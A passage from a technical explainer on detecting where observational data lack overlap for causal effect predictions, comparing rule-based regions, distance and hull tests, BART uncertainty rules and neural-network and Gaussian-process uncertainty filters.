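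Balanced accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, but for a system that abstains for safety, accepting an unsupported case is the worse error. Suppose 800 of 1,000 new cases are unsupported. At the error rates in the table, OverRule would accept 302 cases, of which 120, or 40 percent, are unsupported. MaxBox would accept 162, of which 32, or 20 percent, are unsupported. MaxBox would be the safer filter here despite its lower balanced accuracy, though it would reject 70 of the 200 supported cases, compared with 18 for OverRule. Oberst and colleagues suggest that MaxBox accepts fewer unsupported people because it does not have to keep a fixed share of the overlap set. OverRule users can move in the same direction by lowering that share, β, which was 0.9 in this test.

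The rules sensibly excluded people with a high income but no degree, and people whose income changed sharply between 1974 and 1975, because the data contain few people in either group.

Another study compared opioid prescriptions after surgery with doses above and below the 85th percentile. OverRule's region included 27 percent of patients, and the MaxBox region included 17 percent. Their balanced accuracies were 0.90 and 0.77, but these figures measure agreement with a random forest propensity model, not with a known region of overlap. If the forest was wrong about a group of patients, rules that reproduced the error would still score well.

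Two surgeons and a medical student reviewed the results. Before seeing any rules, they named musculoskeletal and heart surgery among the surgery types in which they expected to see both high and low doses. OverRule identified both types, and MaxBox only the first. The reviewers were puzzled that one rule split heart patients by whether they had also had urinary surgery. It did so partly because the billing records counted catheters as urinary procedures. A propensity score alone would not have revealed this. The reviewers found a version that described the patients outside the region harder to follow because of its double negatives. One moderated discussion with three reviewers is only slight evidence that clinicians can understand such rules, and the study did not measure how accurately they could apply them to patients.

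### Tests of distance from the data

Other methods test whether a case is close to the data but don't produce a readable rule. They have to compare the case with the records for each action separately, because the hospital's older patients with impaired kidneys would pass a test against all the records and fail only a test against the treated patients.

King and Zeng, in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, explain why distance matters. Suppose two models, g₁ and g₂, agree at a point x* in the middle of the data, and their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂. Then at any other point x

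|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × distance from x to x*

If each model's predicted risk can change by at most half a percentage point per year of age, their predictions for a patient 30 years from x* can differ by up to 30 points, though the models may still agree far from the data.

King and Zeng's main test uses the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the data. With two features, it is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around the plotted points. In the hospital example, if each feature is coded as 0 or 1, the four groups are the corners of a square. The treated patients occupy three corners, so their hull is a triangle. The older patients with impaired kidneys are at the fourth corner, outside the triangle.

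Computing the whole hull is impractical with many features, but testing one case is easy. A case x is inside if there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, none negative and adding up to 1, for which

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ = x

Linear programming takes seconds to find such weights or show that none exist. King and Zeng applied the test to a common question in political science about what would happen if autocracies became democracies, or democracies became autocracies. Only 28.4 percent of 5,814 country-years were inside the hull after the regime type was switched. The data contained autocracies similar enough to Poland in 1990 for a comparison, but none similar enough to Canada in 1996.

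The hull can include empty space in the middle of the data, so a case there still counts as inside. With many features, the hull excludes almost every new case. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show that the number of records has to grow exponentially with the number of features to keep new cases inside. They reduced 50,000 images of handwritten digits to randomly chosen combinations of pixels and tested whether new images fell inside the hull. The share inside was 83 percent with 10 combinations, 12 percent with 20 and zero with 30, even though the new images were the same kind as the old ones.

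Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull does not by itself predict poor performance, since image models work well there. That is good evidence against using the hull as a filter when there are many features, but weak evidence that counterfactual predictions outside the hull are accurate. Developers know that image models work there because they can check the answers, but they can't check a predicted outcome under a treatment the patient didn't receive.

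Political scientists had a similar dispute. Sambanis and Michaelides (2008), in *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference*, found in simulations that King and Zeng's tests often flagged extrapolation where there was no risk of bias, especially with few records per feature. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, replied that their tests may be too conservative, but only if certain untestable assumptions are correct. Both points can hold, because a hull test is informative when it uses four important features but mostly reflects the number of features when it uses 40.

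A distance test can detect an empty space inside the hull. One version measures how far a new case is from its nearest neighbours among the patients who received each action. King and Zeng instead count the recorded cases within a certain radius, using the Gower distance:

distance between cases i and j = (1/K) × Σₖ |xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ| / rₖ

Here K is the number of features and rₖ is the range of feature k in the data. They suggest a radius of roughly the average distance between all pairs of cases, which was about 0.1 in the democracy data. About a quarter of the country-years were within that radius of a democratic Hungary in 1989, and almost none were that close to a democratic Saudi Arabia in 1996.

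Averaging over features can hide an important difference. An older patient with impaired kidneys and a treated patient of the same age with normal kidneys differ on one of two yes-or-no features, so the distance between them is 0.5. If the hospital adds 18 features on which they agree, the distance falls to 0.05 and the treated patient looks close. Distances also become less informative as unrelated features accumulate. For d independent, normally distributed features on the same scale, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two random cases is √(2/d) of its mean. This ratio is 100 percent for 2 features and 10 percent for 200, so with many features the nearest patient may be hardly nearer than a typical one.

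One-class classifiers learn a boundary around a single group of cases. Oberst and colleagues fitted one-class support vector machines to each group in the job-training data and accepted people inside both boundaries. The balanced accuracy was 0.82, and the method accepted 22 percent of unsupported people. These classifiers measured similarity as a function of distance, so they also work poorly when many features make all distances alike. Their boundary depends heavily on how quickly similarity falls with distance. It covers empty space if similarity falls too slowly, and breaks into separate regions around individual cases if similarity falls too fast.

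An isolation forest finds unusual cases without calculating distances. It repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features until each case is alone, which tends to take fewer splits for unusual cases. Ishwaran and Blackstone (2025), in *Harnessing the power of virtual (digital) twins*, used this method to compare 19 hospitals on 52,792 heart operations. They trained a forest on each hospital's own patients, then scored patients from elsewhere to see whether that hospital's model could reasonably predict their outcomes. They excluded patients who looked more unusual than 95 percent of the hospital's own, calling them "bad virtual twins". This cutoff is a heuristic that they say others can adjust. It is based on how unusual a patient is for that hospital, and doesn't measure how wrong the prediction is likely to be.

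Many irrelevant features also weaken an isolation forest, because most of its random splits then fall on them. Ishwaran and Blackstone had 367 features, so they first selected those that best predicted the outcome. The other tests also work better with a short list of features chosen for their importance to the outcome. But the system can then fail to flag a new patient who is unlike all the others on a feature left off the list.

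### Readable or accurate

Shorter descriptions are easier to check but fit the region less well. *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing* (2021) suggests plotting a decision tree's accuracy against its number of conditions, to show how much accuracy each extra condition adds. Decision trees suit gaps created by rules, such as prescribing rules, because these usually consist of a few thresholds. Trees are harder to read than a box in one respect, because the limit on one feature can depend on which branch a patient is in.

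A team can also use both boundaries, making a prediction only when the accurate filter and the readable rules both accept a case. At the error rates in the job-training table, this would accept at most 10 percent of unsupported people and reject at most 18 percent of supported ones. Every patient who gets a prediction would then fit the published description. If the team uses only the accurate filter, the description will be wrong for some patients, and readers can't tell which ones.

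Describing the gaps in support is sometimes simpler than describing the supported region. Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, find these gaps with Positivity Regression Trees. The method fits small trees to one feature at a time, then to pairs and larger combinations, and reports every group above a minimum size in which too few people received an action. In a survey of university students, they looked for groups in which almost nobody was highly religious and found 14. One consisted of 57 students who had experienced violence in childhood and whose parents' education fell within certain ranges. An estimated 2 percent of them were highly religious, just below the threshold of 2.1 percent.

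Two percent of 57 students is one student. Chatton and colleagues judged that the gap arose by chance, since nothing about parents' education prevents a student from being religious. The method also works only with groups that exist in the data, so it cannot report a combination of features that nobody has.

The definition of the region can also depend on the outcome. In *Characterizing Underrepresentation when Generalizing Causal Survival Estimates*, Liu, McGrath and colleagues (2026) extend the results of a job-training trial to all eligible adults in the United States. They count a group as underrepresented only if it makes the estimated effect much less precise, so a group that is rare in the trial can stay in the region if its outcomes are very predictable. Across the whole target population, training raised the chance of finding work within 24 months by an estimated 2.7 percentage points,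 with a 95 percent interval from −10.5 to +15.9. Restricting the estimate to the well-supported groups narrowed the interval by 60 percent, but the narrower interval applies only to those groups. Their method also searches many trees that fit almost equally well, which is useful because the data may justify several boundaries and a single tree gives only one.

### What to publish

Clinical trials publish eligibility criteria so that doctors can judge whether the results apply to their patients, and Oberst and colleagues want the same for observational studies. A statement of the supported region should include the hospital and period the records come from, the actions compared, and the rules with their units. It should give the number of patients under each action in every group the rules describe, and the values of α, ε and any minimum group size. It should also report how often the rules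 disagree with the filter they approximate, separately for patients wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected, and the share of patients for whom the system will make a prediction.

Each important gap needs a stated reason. For the hospital in the earlier example, the entry might read, "We make no prediction for patients aged 70 or over with impaired kidneys. None of 200 such patients took the drug, because hospital policy forbids it." A doctor can check that reason against the policy, and if the policy changes, the team will know which part of the region to review.

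## Using the outcome model's uncertainty to flag unsupported cases

Propensity scores and distance tests ignore outcomes, so they can't show whether a feature that separates treated from untreated patients is relevant to recovery, or whether a sparse region still has enough patients for a useful prediction. An outcome model provides information about both. Many functions fit the same records about equally well, and their predictions tend to agree except where records are scarce. A system can therefore fit many plausible outcome functions, compute the treatment effect for a new case under each, and abstain if the results vary too much.

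### Measuring the disagreement

Bayesian models produce such a collection. They start from a prior distribution over possible outcome functions and update it with the records to get a posterior distribution, which gives more weight to functions that fit well. Write ω for the parameters of one function drawn from the posterior, and μ₁(x; ω) and μ₀(x; ω) for the average outcomes it predicts with and without treatment. Jesson and colleagues use the law of total variance to split the uncertainty about a case's individual effect into two parts:

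Var[Y(1) − Y(0) | x] = E_ω[Var(Y(1) − Y(0) | x, ω)] + Var_ω[μ₁(x; ω) − μ₀(x; ω)]

The first, aleatoric term is the variation in individual effects that would remain if we knew the outcome function exactly, averaged over the draws. The second, epistemic term is the variance of the CATE across the draws, so it is zero when every draw gives the same CATE, however noisy the individual outcomes are. A filter for unsupported cases uses only the epistemic term.

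To estimate it, take M draws from the posterior, compute the effect τₘ = μ₁(x; ωₘ) − μ₀(x; ωₘ) for each, and subtract the square of the average from the average of the squares:

(1/M) Σ τₘ² − ((1/M) Σ τₘ)²

The table shows five made-up draws for two groups in the hospital example, with recovery rates in percent and effects in percentage points.

| Draw | Under 70, normal kidneys: untreated | Treated | Effect | 70 or over, impaired kidneys: untreated | Treated | Effect |
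|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 70 | +10 | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| 2 | 57 | 74 | +17 | 63 | 80 | +17 |
| 3 | 63 | 74 | +11 | 63 | 30 | −33 |
| 4 | 57 | 66 | +9 | 57 | 70 | +13 |
| 5 | 63 | 66 | +3 | 57 | 40 | −17 |

For the younger patients, the squared effects average 120 and the square of the average effect is 100, so the variance is 20 and the standard deviation is 4.5 points. For the older patients, the same two figures are 372.2 and 25, which gives a variance of 347.2 and a standard deviation of 18.6 points. Of that variance, 340 comes from the rate on the drug, which none of the older patients took. A filter that abstains when the standard deviation is above 10 points would keep the predictions for the younger patients and reject those for the older ones.

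The effect has to be calculated as the difference between the two rates within each draw. If a model's draws raise or lower both rates together, the effect can have little uncertainty even though both rates are uncertain.

Estimating the aleatoric term takes an extra assumption, because nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient. Suppose 60 percent of a group recover without a drug and 70 percent with it. The drug may help 10 percent of them and harm nobody, or help 40 percent and harm 30 percent. The records would look the same, but the variance of the individual effect would be 0.09 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Jesson (2023), in *Structural and Statistical Uncertainty in Observational Causal Machine Learning at Scale*, concedes that this problem affects the epistemic term too. In some models, its formula requires a value for the noise in the difference between the two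 outcomes, so the estimates may always be biased. Jesson defends them because they work in tests. A bias that leaves the order of the cases unchanged doesn't affect a system that only ranks them, but it does matter if the system compares the uncertainty with a limit in percentage points.

A more serious weakness is that the spread of the draws for the older patients comes from the prior. The draws vary only as much as the model allows, and the additive model described earlier computes this group's effect from the other three. If 60 percent of patients recover with or without the drug, the standard error of that estimate is about 12 points. With a hundred times as many records, it would fall to 1.2 points and the older patients would pass the filter, even though none of them had taken the drug. The method works only if the model can represent functions that disagree where data are missing.

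### Overlap only on the features that matter

Hill and Su (2013), in *Assessing Lack of Common Support in Causal Inference Using Bayesian Nonparametrics*, argue that requiring overlap on every recorded feature discards cases needlessly. Some of the features that analysts add for the sake of ignorability turn out to be unnecessary. Hill and Su therefore ask only for common causal support:

0 < Pr(A = 1 | W) < 1

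where W is any subset of the features X that is enough for ignorability, so that Y(1), Y(0) ⊥ A | W. The two surgeons described earlier illustrate the difference. Overlap is poor if X includes the surgeon's name, but W can leave out this instrument, and the same patients then have common causal support.

An outcome model can approximate this without anyone choosing W. The more a feature influences the predicted outcome, the more a gap in that feature adds to the disagreement between draws.

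But the outcome data can't fully establish that a feature is irrelevant. In the hospital example, age makes no difference to the drug's effect among patients with normal kidneys. If age also made no difference to recovery among patients with impaired kidneys, treated or not, we could use the 50 younger patients who took the drug to predict outcomes for the older ones. The records can show whether age matters among untreated patients with impaired kidneys, but not among treated ones, who were all under 70. A model that gives age little weight because it had little influence elsewhere is extrapolating, and its low uncertainty is justified only if the extrapolation is right.

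Methods that adjust for a learned summary of the features, chosen to have better overlap than the features themselves, face a similar risk. *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap* notes that such summaries can lose information about confounders, and that developers of these methods have typically either not checked for this loss or assumed it does not happen.

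### Three rules for discarding cases

Hill and Su use Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which adds up many small decision trees and provides posterior draws of the total. They recommend 100 trees instead of the usual 200 because using fewer trees helps separate important features from unimportant ones.

Write sᵢ(a) for the posterior standard deviation of the average outcome predicted for case i under action a. For a case that received action a, sᵢ(a) measures the uncertainty about the action taken and sᵢ(1 − a) the uncertainty about the other one. Hill and Su propose three rules, each of which discards case i if its inequality holds:

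- **1 sd rule:** sᵢ(1 − a) > maxⱼ sⱼ(a) + sd[sⱼ(a)], taken over all cases j that received action a
- **0.10 rule:** (sᵢ(1 − a) / sᵢ(a))² > 2.706
- **0.05 rule:** (sᵢ(1 − a) / sᵢ(a))² > 3.841

The 1 sd rule compares a case's counterfactual uncertainty with the largest uncertainty about any outcome under the action taken, plus one standard deviation so that small chance differences do not push a case over the limit. The two ratio rules discard a case if its counterfactual standard deviation is more than 1.64 or 1.96 times its own factual one. These limits come from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is used as a rough benchmark.

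The 1 sd rule works best if outcomes vary about equally under both actions. Hill and Su point out a different problem with the ratio rules, which can discard a case because its factual outcome is unusually well known. Among the hospital's younger patients with impaired kidneys, 50 took the drug and 150 did not. If a model estimated both rates from this group alone, with equal variances, the squared ratio for an untreated patient would be 150/50 = 3. The 0.10 rule would discard all 150 untreated patients, even though 50 similar patients took the drug, and would still do so with ten times as many records. In such a model, the ratio rules act as propensity cut-offs for untreated patients, at 0.27 for the 0.10 rule and 0.21 for the 0.05 rule. BART shares information between groups, so its ratios will differ.

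All three rules apply to people in a study, who have already received one of the actions, whereas a new patient has received neither. One natural way to adapt the 1 sd rule is to compute an uncertainty limit for each action from the recorded cases that received it, and abstain if the model's uncertainty for the patient exceeds the limit under either action. The ratio rules are harder to adapt because a new patient has no factual outcome whose uncertainty could go in the denominator.

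### How the rules performed

Hill and Su begin with 120 simulated students whose only feature was a pretest score, which was much higher in the treated group. The true average effect among treated students was 12.2 points. BART estimated 9.5, with a 95 percent interval from 7.7 to 11.8 that missed the true value. All three rules discarded the same 29 high-scoring students as a standard propensity rule, which drops treated cases whose propensity scores lie outside the range of the untreated. For the remaining students, the true average effect was 8.0, and BART estimated 8.2.

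The methods diverge in an example with two features, one that affects only the treatment and one that affects only the outcome. The true effect is 1 for everyone. Hill and Su deleted every untreated case with a positive value of the first feature, which leaves a large gap in overlap but no gap in common causal support.

| Rule, followed by estimation method | Treated cases dropped, of 112 | Estimated effect | Standard error |
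|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity range, weighting | 62 | 1.40 | 0.42 |
| 1 sd rule, BART | 7 | 1.12 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 rule, BART | 18 | 1.17 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 rule, BART | 0 | 1.13 | 0.27 |

The propensity rule discarded more than half the treated cases because of a feature that did not affect the outcome. The 1 sd rule dropped only a few cases, all at the edge of the data.

In another example, both features affect treatment and outcome, and deleting the untreated cases with positive values of both leaves a real gap in overlap. Hill and Su made this gap more or less harmful by changing how strongly the two features interact in their effect on the outcome. The propensity rule dropped the same cases either way because it doesn't use outcomes. With the stronger interaction, matching on the remaining cases gave an estimate of 0.13 and weighting gave 0.05, while the true effect was 1. The BART estimates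 were between 0.70 and 0.83, and the 1 sd and 0.10 rules dropped more cases than they had with the weaker interaction.

The 0.05 rule dropped nobody, even with the stronger interaction. This did little damage to the average effect estimate, which was about as good as those from the other two BART rules. But a system that used this rule to decide which individuals to make predictions for would have included every treated case in the empty quadrant. Each of these examples is a single simulated dataset, so they illustrate how the rules work but give little evidence of how often they fail.

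Hill and Su also simulated 32 scenarios 200 times each, comparing the BART rules with propensity scores from logistic regression and two other, more flexible models. BART had its clearest advantage when treatment depended on the features in a complicated way but had the same effect on everyone. When treatment assignment was simple, the methods performed about equally well. The 1 sd rule was the most reliable overall, though not the best in every scenario. BART did poorly in one scenario with 50 features, most of them irrelevant, and four treated cases for every untreated one. These results concern average effects, so they are indirect evidence about predictions for individuals.

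The uncertainty scores can also help describe a gap in overlap. In a simulation with 600 cases and 40 features, Hill and Su deleted untreated cases from two regions, only one of which was defined by features that affected the outcome. They fitted a small decision tree to the cases' scores under the 1 sd rule, and it split almost entirely on the two features that defined that region. A tree fitted to the propensity scores split on several features unrelated to either treatment or outcome.

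In real data nobody knows the right answer, and the rules can disagree widely. Hill and Su compared 271 children whose mothers breastfed for at least nine months with 1,832 whose mothers did not breastfeed, to estimate how prolonged breastfeeding would have affected the second group's reading and maths scores. The propensity rule discarded 168 of the 1,832, mostly because of their mothers' scores on an aptitude test. The 1 sd and 0.05 rules discarded none, and the 0.10 rule discarded 93 for reading and 53 for maths. Hill and Su think the BART rules probably reflect the data better, since aptitude scores were unbalanced between the groups but did overlap. However, 30 of the non-breastfed children had spent longer in hospital after birth than any child in the other group, and the 1 sd rule kept them too. These 30 barely affect an average over 1,832 children, but a prediction for any one of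 them would be made without a closely comparable breastfed child.

Some statisticians object to using outcomes when choosing which cases to keep, because an analyst could adjust the selection until the effect looks right. Hill and Su reply that analysts can do the same with propensity models by re-estimating the effect after each revision. They recommend fitting one outcome model and fixing the discard rule in advance. The objection is weaker for a deployed system, whose developers can set the rule on training data and check it on separate records.

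Hu, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of Causal Effects of Multiple Treatments in Observational Studies*, extended the method to three treatments. They found the 1 sd rule too lenient and removed its buffer. In simulations with weak overlap, their version discarded 38 percent of the reference group, while a propensity rule discarded 86 percent. With strong overlap, the figures were 0.2 and 13 percent. Discarding also reduced the bias of the BART estimates considerably when overlap was weak. In a study of 11,980 lung cancer patients, of whom only 396 had robotic surgery, the rule excluded nobody. The rule drops a patient only if the uncertainty is too high for both of the treatments the patient did not receive, but a system that recommends one of three treatments should abstain if any of them lacks support, or leave that treatment out of the comparison.

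### Extending the idea to neural networks

BART suits tables with a moderate number of features. For images or whole medical records, developers usually use neural networks, but an ordinary network gives a single prediction with no measure of epistemic uncertainty. Jesson and colleagues adapted several networks to estimate this uncertainty and compared ways of rejecting cases. They knew of no earlier such comparison for CATE estimates.

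They treat a lack of overlap as a shift in a model's inputs, as described earlier. This follows from Bayes' rule, by which the distribution of features among treated cases is

p(x | A = 1) = e(x) p(x) / Pr(A = 1)

If e(x) is close to zero, cases like x rarely appear among the records used to fit the model of treated outcomes, even if they are common overall. If p(x) is close to zero, such cases are rare under both actions. A single measure of uncertainty can therefore flag both the older patient with impaired kidneys and the nine-year-old.

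Jesson and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout to get draws from a network. Dropout was originally a way to prevent overfitting, and it switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this during prediction, so each pass gives a slightly different answer. They made 100 passes for each case and treated the results as approximate draws from the posterior. One of their models, the T-learner, has two networks, one fitted to treated cases and the other to untreated ones.

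### A test in which propensity scores mislead

Jesson and colleagues built a dataset called CEMNIST, in which each "patient" is an image of a handwritten digit and the digit determines the effect of treatment.

| Digit | Training images | Treated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6,000 | about 666 | −1 |
| 2 | about 666 | all | +1 |
| Each other odd digit | about 666 | about 333 | −1 |
| Each other even digit | about 666 | about 333 | +1 |

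Every image of a 2 was treated, so a good filter should reject the twos first. It should reject the nines last because, although their propensity score is only 1/9, they include twice as many treated images as any other digit except 2, and far more untreated ones. If outcomes are equally noisy, the variance formula given earlier implies that the variance of the estimated effect for nines is less than a third of that for a digit with 333 treated and 333 untreated images.

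Propensity trimming gets this wrong. Jesson and colleagues say an analyst looking at the distribution of scores could reasonably choose cut-offs of about 0.05 and 0.75. The upper cut-off correctly removes the twos, but the lower one starts to remove nines. Trimming also keeps the digits with a score of 0.5, although the data are less informative about them.

The next table gives the T-learner's error on the cases each rejection method kept. The error is the square root of the average squared difference between the estimated and true CATE.

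| Dataset | Share rejected | Random rejection | Propensity trimming | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEMNIST | 50% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| IHDP | 10% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| IHDP with covariate shift | 50% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| ACIC 2016 | 10% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Filtering by uncertainty gave the lowest error for all six models on all four datasets, but it could not make a model accurate if the model had failed to learn the task. On CEMNIST, where every true effect is −1 or +1, BART's error was about 2 whichever cases the filter removed.

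IHDP comes from the Infant Health and Development Program, a randomised experiment on whether home visits by specialists improved children's test scores. The benchmark version has 747 children and 25 features. Its creator removed children with non-white mothers from the treated group to make it differ from the control group, then simulated the outcomes. ACIC 2016, from a data analysis competition, has 4,802 cases with 58 real features and simulated treatments and outcomes.

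For the covariate-shift test, Jesson and colleagues removed all children of unmarried mothers, about half the total, from the training data but left them in the test data. They also hid marital status, so the models had to detect the unfamiliar children from other features. This produced the largest gain after CEMNIST, but the comparison was uneven because propensity scores are not meant to detect groups missing from the training data. Oberst and colleagues' overlap set would have been a fairer baseline. The unaltered IHDP and ACIC datasets test overlap better, and using uncertainty lowered the error from 0.9 to 0.7 on IHDP and from 2.0 to 1.5 on ACIC.

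### Training on flipped treatments

Jesson and colleagues also tried to raise uncertainty directly during training through negative sampling, which penalises confident predictions on inputs from outside the training data. This is usually impractical because there are too many possible unfamiliar inputs to sample. For overlap, however, the relevant inputs are easy to construct by flipping the treatment in each record. For an untreated patient, this gives the same patient with treatment, whose outcome nobody observed.

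They applied negative sampling to CEVAE, a model that tries to infer the true confounders from noisy measurements of them. For each flipped record, training used no outcome and penalised the model for inferring anything about the confounders beyond its prior. In a one-dimensional illustration, this raised uncertainty where overlap failed and made it rise more sharply at the boundary. It had no measurable benefit on CEMNIST. With half the cases rejected, the error was 0.037 with negative sampling and 0.033 without it, a difference well within the standard errors. Flipping also creates these records for patients with good overlap, and only the real records of similar patients under the other action can keep the uncertainty low there.

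### What simulated outcomes leave untested

Simulated outcomes make it possible to calculate the error of every predicted effect, which real records never allow, but they also remove several difficulties a real system would face. Because the simulations generate outcomes from recorded features, ignorability largely holds by design. Real patients differ in unrecorded ways, and a model can predict the wrong effect for them with low uncertainty. *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models* assumes there is no hidden confounding, and *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) states that the earlier method's uncertainty covers only poor overlap and unfamiliar cases. If doctors consistently gave a drug to patients who looked stronger than their records suggest, more records would make the draws agree on the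 same biased effect.

The scoring also favored abstention, because Jesson and colleagues never counted a withheld recommendation as an error, as though the expert who took over always chose correctly. And because every method rejected a fixed share of cases, the tests measured how well uncertainty ranks cases. A method can rank them well even if its intervals are much too narrow, so the results do not show that a standard deviation of, say, 5 points is accurate.

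*Improving Image-Based Precision Medicine with Uncertainty-Aware Causal Models* (2023) tested a related idea on real outcomes from multiple sclerosis trials. The model recommended the drug laquinimod only to patients whose estimated probability of benefit exceeded a threshold. Among the recommended patients, the difference in later lesion counts between those on the drug and those on placebo grew as the threshold rose. This suggests that a model's uncertainty can help find patients who respond to a drug that did not work for the trial group as a whole. The test provides little evidence about detecting missing overlap, because patients of every kind can receive either treatment in a randomised trial.

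### What later work confirmed and corrected

The main finding has held up with other kinds of model. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) repeated the IHDP tests with an ensemble of five networks and with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of smooth functions, built on top of a neural network. When half the cases were rejected under covariate shift, rejecting by uncertainty instead of at random cut the ensemble's error from 1.74 to 1.19 and the Gaussian process model's from 1.63 to 1.05. It had cut the error of a dropout network of the type used in the ensemble from 2.2 to 1.2. The Gaussian process model had the lowest error partly because its predictions were better to start with. The dropout network's error fell by a larger percentage in this test, but the Gaussian process model's fell by a larger percentage on the unaltered IHDP data.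 *To Predict or to Reject* (2023) applies a similar combination of neural network and Gaussian process to people connected in a network.

Dropout itself has fared worse. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted several models to simulated curves with a gap in the middle of the data. The uncertainty of a Gaussian process and a fully Bayesian neural network grew inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout network's uncertainty stayed roughly constant and was sometimes lower in the gap than where it had data. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starting points gave a more sensible pattern, because those networks disagreed most where data were scarce. The tests used small networks on problems with one or two inputs, so they don't overturn the IHDP results, but they show that dropout uncertainty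 can fail to rise in the kind of gap a filter needs to detect.

Studies of treatment outcomes have also found that dropout intervals are too narrow. In *Bayesian Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2023), intervals from an earlier dropout model contained the true outcome less often than stated. *Conformal Prediction for Causal Effects of Continuous Treatments* (2024) reports that dropout intervals often missed the true outcome in simulated data. *DiffPO* (2024) attributes such failures to dropout's crude approximation of the posterior.

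Better methods for estimating effects have not removed the need for a filter. *Overlap-Adaptive Regularization for Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation* (Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading methods still often perform poorly where overlap is low. It proposes constraining the model more heavily in those regions, which reduced errors in simulations. This could also make the models in an ensemble agree more closely where there is little evidence, so a team that adopts the method should check that the estimated uncertainty still rises there. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) lists as an open problem how to construct intervals whose width reflects limited data, poor overlap and hidden confounding together.

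### Using both filters

Jesson and colleagues presented uncertainty as a replacement for propensity trimming, but Gutman and colleagues recommend abstaining if either the propensity score or the outcome model's uncertainty flags a patient. The two filters fail in different circumstances. An additive outcome model's predictions may have low uncertainty for the hospital's older patients with impaired kidneys, but their propensity score of zero excludes them. The nine-year-old may pass the propensity cut-offs, but a suitable outcome model's predictions for such a patient will be uncertain.

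The combination also rejects every case that either filter rejects unnecessarily, and on CEMNIST it would reject nines that the outcome model predicts well. A team can limit this by using the propensity score only to exclude patients who had almost no chance of receiving one of the actions, and using the outcome model's uncertainty to filter the rest.

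## Choosing a model whose uncertainty grows away from the data

A filter based on an outcome model's uncertainty works only if that uncertainty rises where there are few or no records. A model's intervals may widen, stay the same or shrink as cases get farther from the records.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a prior distribution over functions. It treats a function's values at any set of points as jointly normal, with correlations that fall as the points move apart. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

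k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / b)

The setting b controls how quickly the correlation falls with distance.

The case of a single noiseless observation shows what happens to the uncertainty. Rescale the outcome so that, before we see any data, the function f has mean 0 and variance 1 everywhere. Suppose we then learn f(x₀) exactly and want to predict f(x), and the correlation between the two is k. Joint normality lets us write

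f(x) = k × f(x₀) + √(1 − k²) × z

where z is a standard normal variable independent of f(x₀). Only the second term is still unknown, so the prediction is k × f(x₀) and its variance is 1 − k². At k = 0.8 the variance is 0.36. At k = 0.1 it is 0.99, so the observation has told us almost nothing. If the feature is age and √b is 20 years, these correlations correspond to distances of about 9 and 30 years.

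With many noisy observations, the variance becomes

Var[f(x)] = 1 − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*

where K contains the correlations between the recorded cases, k* the correlations between the new case and each record, and σ² is the noise variance. For given settings, the recorded outcomes don't appear in this formula. The width depends only on where the records are.

A team can predict an effect by fitting one Gaussian process to treated cases and another to untreated ones, then adding the two variances to get the variance of the effect. For the hospital's older patients with impaired kidneys, the untreated variance would be small. The treated variance would be larger, and how much larger would depend on how strongly the kernel correlates these patients with the nearest treated ones.

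The variance cannot exceed its starting value of 1, and the prediction returns to the overall average as k approaches zero. The interval therefore has a maximum width, usually set by how much outcomes vary in the records. If outcomes vary much more outside the data, even the widest interval is too narrow.

*Inference at the data's edge* (Cho, Kim and Hazlett, 2024) gives two practical limits. Standard computation is feasible only for samples in the thousands, and the method's behaviour with many features has been studied too little. Irrelevant features can also distort the kernel's distances, as they do in the distance tests described earlier.

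### Linear models and collapsing intervals

Linear regression intervals do widen, but for a different reason. With one feature, the variance of the predicted average outcome is

σ² × (1/n + (x − x̄)² / S)

where x̄ is the average of the feature and S is the sum of squared deviations from it. The width depends on the distance from the average, whether or not there are any records nearby. Suppose 50 treated patients are aged 40 and another 50 are aged 80. The standard error is 0.14σ at either age, but only 0.10σ at age 60, in the middle of a 40-year gap. As with the additive model described earlier, more records at the same two ages would shrink all of these standard errors.

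Kernel regularized least squares (KRLS) produces the same curve as a Gaussian process with the same kernel and settings, but computes its uncertainty differently. Its prediction is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the records, and its standard errors cover only the uncertainty in the weights. With one record, the prediction is a weight c times the kernel value k, so its variance is k² × Var(c).

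| Correlation with the record | Gaussian process variance | KRLS variance, as a share of its value at the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1% |

Every curve that KRLS can fit with this kernel returns to the overall average far from the data, so its intervals shrink around that average. Cho and colleagues illustrate this by fitting models to feature values between −3 and 1 and extrapolating to 3. Only the Gaussian process's band contained the true curve everywhere between 1 and 3.

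### Why studies of BART seem to disagree

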